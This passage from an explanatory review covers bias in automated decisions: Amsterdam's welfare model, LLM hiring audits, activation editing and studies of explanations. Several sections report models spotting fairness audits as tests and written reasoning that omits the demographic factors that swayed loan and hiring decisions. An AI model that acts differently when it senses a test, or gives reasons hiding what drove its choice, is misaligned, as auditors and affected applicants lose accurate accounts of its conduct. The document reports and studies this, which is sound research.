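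The reversal has several possible causes. The weights came from past investigations, so they may have overcorrected if the groups differed less among new applicants. The mix of applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged live cases differently. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, that 22% relative difference would be only about two standard errors from zero.

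Running the original model on the pilot applications would help separate these explanations. If that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, reweighting could not be the main cause. The city gave Lighthouse Reports results for both versions of the model and for the pilot data, which may allow this comparison, but the published analysis does not explain the reversal. Retraining would be harder because the city could not reproduce the original split of the data into training and test sets.

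Amsterdam has gone back to having caseworkers screen applications. The city's own analysis found that the caseworkers' screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases.

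## Finding the source of bias in large language models

Amsterdam's officials knew their model's features and could reweight its training data, but an employer that uses a large language model to screen CVs usually doesn't know the model's features and can't reweight its data. The developer first trains such a model to predict text from a vast collection of writing, then trains it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. Most developers don't publish this data, so outside auditors can't search it for faulty records or use influence functions.

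Text also has no fixed list of features. An employer can delete the name from a CV, but other details still signal a person's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups. The language models they tested identified ethnicity almost perfectly, and for one model the languages alone were enough. But removing the languages may not help. When Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made the languages identical, nine models still recovered the intended group about 76% of the time from the rest of the text.

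### Swapping names in identical applications

The usual audit is a flip test in which the auditor changes only the name on an application. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications with distinctively Black and White names, and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (pairs where only the White name succeeds − pairs where only the Black name succeeds) / all pairs

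For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. No later model significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, the largest gap being 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives both gaps for five of the models.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
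| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The three gaps between −0.14 and +0.11 are too small to distinguish from zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias by changing the later stage of training. That is plausible, but the audit includes only one model from 2023, and the models also differ in size, design and data.

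*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a smaller audit of newer models, found less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They fixed their main test in advance and made 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups, none of which was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured in rankings.

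When four candidates had the same application under different names, the models always ranked them equal, and 89% of the time they described the request as a fairness or bias test. Recognising the test doesn't prove that they were hiding a preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran relied instead on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker applications, because the models rarely recognised them as tests. These rankings could rule out a hiring penalty as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid, but not a penalty of that size in lending or triage. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

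The bias an audit finds can also depend on which output it measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In Gao and colleagues' audit, however, most of the newer models favoured women for interviews. An auditor who looked only at interviews could miss a gap in salary estimates.

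Keita and colleagues' male and female CVs differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording.

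### Passing a simple test and failing a realistic one

An employer's prompt usually contains more than a CV and a question. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether the extra detail affects bias. The researchers took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The researchers then added details such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the racial gaps in interview rates for leading commercial models.

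| Prompt | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| With a description of Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| With a description of Meta, reasoning before the answer | Not measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returns |

The gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points with the simple prompt to 11 with the description of Meta. The gaps always favoured Black candidates and women.

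If removing the company description closes the gap, the description is a source of the disparity, but that doesn't explain why the model reacts to it. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity, such as "people from all backgrounds", were causing the gaps. When they removed all these phrases and reran the test, the gaps stayed about the same size, so the phrases were not the main cause.

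Small differences in wording affect models' answers less than they first appear to. In *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), eight models answered questions about 200 stereotypes. Five equivalent wordings of a question produced different answers for 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype. Some of this variation is noise, since asking the same question three times gave inconsistent answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings.

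The rules for answering can have a much larger effect. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below four-fifths. When they allowed ties, most models tied the candidates at least 94% of the time. The forced choices also depended strongly on the order of the candidates, so the 0.39 is weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants it could score equally.

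Results also depend on how the auditor signals a person's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They measured how each cue changed a model's answers across the questions. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, but only 0.66 between different cues for the same group. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others the opposite.

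Audits are a poor way to rank models by bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit tools on ten leading models. The tools' rankings agreed more than chance would predict only for age bias, and that result was fragile. An employer that wants to know whether its own system is biased needs to audit the prompt, the kind of answer and the model it uses.

### Reasons that leave out the bias

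The reasoning a language model writes before it answers can mislead an auditor looking for the cause of its decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to hint at a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the hints shifted the models' answers, but that the written reasoning never mentioned them.

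Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. They searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender, even where the gaps were significant. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of the signal in its reasoning.

These searches work only if the auditor already suspects race or gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a method that proposes its own suspects:

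1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests what might influence a decision, such as religion or a formal tone.
2. A language model rewrites each application in two versions, one that strengthens the suspected factor and one that weakens or removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
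5. Another model reads the reasons wherever the decision changed. The method reports a factor if at most 30% of those responses cite it.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found gaps of 1.5 to 6 percentage points that the models' outputs mostly did not mention. All the gender gaps favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic gaps favoured minorities. Using the same method, the researchers also found factors that earlier audits had not looked for, such as a formal tone, which two Gemma models favoured in loan applications.

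In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision because of one sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

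One race-related factor was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention doesn't prove that the factor affected the decision. In loan cases, Grok's responses often noted a person's background and described it as irrelevant. The method counts such a denial as a mention, so it could miss a bias that a response denies.

To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly apply particular biases. The method found 34 of the 40 planted biases, though these may be easier to find than natural ones. Rewriting an application can also change more than the suspected factor. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, but it may have missed some flawed ones.

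A model's stated reasons can be true even when they leave something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, debt may really count against an applicant who is close to the threshold, while religion tips the decision. If the model mentions only the debt, its reasons are incomplete, and an auditor couldn't learn from them that religion mattered.

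Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's test, reasoning before answering removed the gap under one prompt. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale reduced disparities in some of the 18 models they tested and increased them in others, with a slight increase on average.

### Removing race from a model's activations

If a developer publishes a model's parameters, auditors can examine its internal computations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a combination of these numbers that rises or falls with the concept.

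Karvonen and Marks looked for directions for race and gender, then removed the differences along them. For race, the steps at each layer are:

1. Run the model on invented texts about Black people and about White people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction, u.
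3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. When the model reads a new CV, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u measures how far an activation lies along the direction. The last step sets this product to the midpoint for every applicant and does not change the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages were (5, 4) and (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), so the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the midpoint between the averages along that direction is 3.9. An applicant with activations (3, 5) lies at 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4. The edit subtracts 1.5 times the direction, which changes the activations to (1.8, 4.1) and moves the applicant to the midpoint.

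The researchers applied this to four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. It cut the gaps in the realistic tests to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In tests where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

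The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Removing the race direction, which came from a separate set of invented texts, greatly reduced this gap. This is evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige or location.

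### What the edit can and cannot show

If removing a direction from a model's activations closes a gap in its decisions between groups, the decisions depended on information along that direction. This is stronger evidence than finding that activations differ between groups, because a model can represent race without using it to make decisions.

Adding a direction is weaker evidence than removing one, because a strong push can change a model's answer through a direction it normally makes little use of. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for a person's expertise by comparing statements from experts and novices. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards "novice" cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95% to 41%, yet expertise didn't appear to guide its ordinary hiring decisions.

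Removing a direction doesn't show that it carries only information about race. In the two-number example, the edit lowered the second number from 5 to 4.1. If that number also reflected work experience, the model would lose some of that information too. Real models show this kind of overlap. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), one way of converting the gender in Llama 2 7B's activations made a separate program 6.7 points less accurate at reading a person's profession from them. A refined version of the method largely avoided this loss.

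The same internal edit does not necessarily reduce bias in every use of a model. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found where a Gemma model represented race in university admissions and edited the same part of its activations in hiring. This cut their measure of bias by 63%, but similar edits in a Llama model did little outside the original task. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, switched off neurons that mattered for prompts with Black-sounding names but not for prompts with White-sounding ones. Average bias fell almost to zero when they tested the edit in the same setting they had used to choose the neurons. It fell by only about 40% when they chose neurons using financial decisions and tested the edit on purchases.

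Some edits increase bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed internal features that affected how Gemma-2-9B linked people to professions. Race and gender stereotypes weakened, and the model could still recognise the group a name suggested. But the same method made the model's assumptions about professions and education more skewed. An auditor therefore has to repeat the whole test after an edit, including for groups and tasks the edit didn't target.

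### Whether finding the place helps to fix it

Researchers often locate a behaviour in particular layers and assume that those are the best places to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts for which the model GPT-J gave the right answer, such as the city where a landmark stands. They scrambled the model's representation of the landmark, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that brought back the right answer seemed to hold the fact.

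The researchers then tried to overwrite each fact at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, because some layers were easier to edit regardless of the fact. Adding information about where each fact seemed to be stored raised this to only 94.8%.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found a similar problem in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, which studied arithmetic mistakes where a model writes a minus instead of a plus. In all five models they tested, the wrong sign mostly took shape in the last quarter of the layers. Removing a direction for the sign corrected 93% of the errors in one case and 4% in another. The edit had little effect on Phi-4 because about 15 of its layers contributed to the sign. Removing random directions had no effect. Auditors could use the same check for race.

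In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), the response to a weak intervention predicted the effect of a stronger one far better than the location did. None of these three studies concerns bias, but they are a reason to doubt claims that identify the source of a bias only from where it appears in the model. Karvonen and Marks avoided the problem by editing every layer and measuring the result.

### Tracing a bias back to training

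Editing a model's activations can't show when the model learned to use race. It may have learned to do so from its original training text, or later from the ratings people gave its answers.

Comparing related models can help narrow down the source of a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which its developer had trained to reason at length, with a related model without that training. On loan applications, both models had the same number of unmentioned biases, but the biases differed. This suggests that the reasoning training changed which biases appeared, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

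A developer could run a stronger test by saving a copy of a model after each training stage and giving every copy the same audit. If the gap first appeared after the stage that used human ratings, the developer could repeat that stage with different ratings and see whether the gap shrank. Outsiders can run this test only on the few models whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate copies.

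## Whether people detect a biased model when shown explanations

Retraining a model or editing its activations takes data, access and time. Many organisations instead rely on a person who sees the model's recommendation, often with an explanation, and makes the final decision. To guard against bias, that person may need to notice that the model treats groups differently, identify the feature responsible and correct their own decisions. Experiments show that people can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at another.

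### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles that linked explanations to fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. Only 29 of the articles studied human participants. Most of the others proposed concepts or tested methods on data.

| Claim: explanations help people... | Assessment by Deck and colleagues |
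|---|---|
| Achieve fairness in general | Too vague, since a transparent model can still be unfair |
| Report whether a model meets a fairness criterion | A protected attribute's importance doesn't settle this |
| Find sources of unfairness | Depends on unstated assumptions about what is fair |
| Reduce unfairness | Same problem, and may make unfairness worse |
| Judge fairness for themselves | Some explanations help in some settings, but others mislead |
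| See a system as fairer | Some evidence that people feel better informed, but mostly inconclusive results on whether they find the process or outcome fairer |
| Act on their own idea of fairness | Limited practical benefit |

Deck and colleagues argue that an explanation should lead people to see a system as fair only if it is fair. They cite one experiment in which ratings of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable, and another in which explanations could raise ratings even when the scenario presented the model as unfair.

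### Noticing a bias

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested people's reactions to an openly discriminatory model. The model predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. On records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

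The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three most similar people in the data. The extra information was accurate but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. For the similar people, the researchers showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

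Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also gave it an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. But the agreement rate covers all eight candidates, so it doesn't show how often participants accepted a prediction that a Black man would fail. Someone who expected everyone to pass would agree with the model about everyone except the Black men.

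Participants' written comments are more direct evidence. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. That group also rated the model lower for racial fairness, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8 in each of the others. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly among the groups.

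Correll and colleagues show that a report can make people trust a discriminatory model more even if every statement in the report is true. They deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's reliance on race and sex, so their experiment doesn't test LIME or SHAP.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested feature attributions in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants on a US lending website would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented the applicants' sex so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time. Some participants saw each applicant's sex. Others saw an invented university instead, with attendance at a women's college as a proxy for sex. In both versions, participants saw model predictions that two of five women and three of five men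 would repay, a disparate impact ratio of 0.67.

Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers calculated these contributions from the weights of a logistic regression, much as SHAP does for a linear model. When the model used sex directly, seeing the chart lowered participants' average rating of the model's fairness by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. When the model used university, the chart had no significant effect. Participants could see that university affected the prediction, but most did not connect it with sex.

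After participants had seen ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all of them that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges had mostly women students. Among participants with the chart, the fairness rating fell by 0.43 for those told only about the failed rule and by 0.66 for those also told about the colleges. Part of the fall may have come from the survey questions about fairness that participants had just answered. But the result suggests that people need both a fairness metric and information about proxies to interpret an attribution.

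### Naming the feature

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than identifying the feature responsible. In the bar exam study, only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model used, and none described its rule correctly. Two of the three named race and family income, but the model did not use income. The task was difficult without feature importance scores, because many different rules could produce the same eight predictions.

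*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied whether explanations help people find a flaw they don't already suspect. The study's 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, assessed models that identified dog breeds in photographs. Some models relied on a spurious signal, an irrelevant pattern that happened to appear with one breed in the training photographs. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious signals.

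Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

- SmoothGrad highlights the parts of the picture that affected the prediction.
- TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the prediction.
- Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on the prediction.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

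| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people less willing to recommend the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. The SmoothGrad group's median ratings were 4 for the sound model and 3 for the flawed one, with or without a warning. TCAV requires the user to choose the concept in advance, so it can help confirm a suspected bias but is less useful for discovering one.

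These ratings show whether people suspected a flaw, not whether they could identify it. The study also used pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about credit or hiring models. An auditor of a loan model already knows to check race and sex, so the unknown signals in this experiment are more like an unexpected proxy, such as a shop's purchase score.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals after all, and proposes a way to measure how well different explanation methods do so. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, people may not notice it.

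### Correcting one's own decisions

People who notice a bias may still follow it. Goyal and colleagues calculated the ratio of women to men whom each participant expected to repay. The bar chart lowered this ratio by 0.13 when the model used sex and by 0.10 when it used university. In both cases, participants expected fewer women to repay, while their predictions for men did not change significantly. The drop when the model used sex is surprising because the same chart had made that model seem less fair.

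The participants' comments suggest that the university chart gave some of them a reason to accept the model's prediction. Some who saw the chart wrote that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after learning that the model was biased, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The chart also made participants' predictions more accurate, by about 4 percentage points when the model used sex and 2 when it used university. Accuracy rose because the researchers had built a link between sex and repayment into the data, so following the biased model often gave the right answer. A lender that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had worked.

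Warnings about the bias helped people who had the university chart. Their ratio rose by 0.10 when they learned that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and by 0.16 when they also learned about the colleges. But the warnings mostly just undid the harm from the chart, and these people's decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither the chart nor a warning.

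Other experiments have found similar problems. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wang and others in which explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped receiving the model's help. In a 2022 study by Schoeffer and others, people overrode a model more often when they thought it was unfair, even when this made the outcome less fair. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that feature importance rarely helps people judge when to rely on an AI's advice, although explanations may make them more confident.

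Most of this evidence comes from members of the public. Professionals might do better, although the doctors who reviewed the health-cost scores in Obermeyer and colleagues' study corrected little of the bias, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

### A warning about bias at the moment of decision

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed people a model's bias instead of the reasons for its predictions. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or refuse parole to invented candidates whose profiles were adapted from the COMPAS data. Half of the candidates of each race and sex had reoffended. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias.

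The researchers simulated both the AI and its bias. The AI's recommendations were correct half the time, and the researchers generated the bias charts from random numbers. The study therefore tests whether a warning changes people's decisions, not whether a tool can find bias in a real model.

The table gives the main results, with gaps in percentage points. The last row shows the gap that chance alone would produce, calculated separately.

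| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Share of parole refusals that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in accuracy expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues measure some of the effects with η², roughly the share of the variation in results due to the difference between conditions. It was 0.21 for the share of refusals that were correct, which they call a large effect, and 0.001 for accuracy. They conclude that the bias chart significantly reduced racial and sex bias compared with people working alone.

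The gaps don't support that conclusion, because they would have shrunk even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Daish and colleagues ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so a chance difference in favour of either race counts as bias. If someone is right 60% of the time for both races and judges four candidates of each, their accuracy for the two races will differ by 27 points on average through luck alone. With 16 of each, the average difference falls to 14 points. The measured gaps by race are no larger than these.

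Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not affect the results significantly. The calculation above suggests otherwise. The gap by sex also shrank about as much as the gap by race, although the chart showed only racial bias. We would expect this if the number of decisions caused the gaps to shrink.

The rise in correct refusals is also hard to interpret. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so refusing parole at random would be correct about half of the time. Yet people working alone scored only 45.3% on this measure, although 60.2% of their decisions were right overall. This may be because the calculation gave a score of zero to people who refused nobody, which is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32.

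The bias chart did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI, which was 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it. The chart also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. When asked about the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time.

A better test would use the same number of decisions in every condition and compare how often people followed the AI when the chart showed high bias and when it showed low bias. If the rates were the same, the warning would not be helping people decide when to trust the AI.
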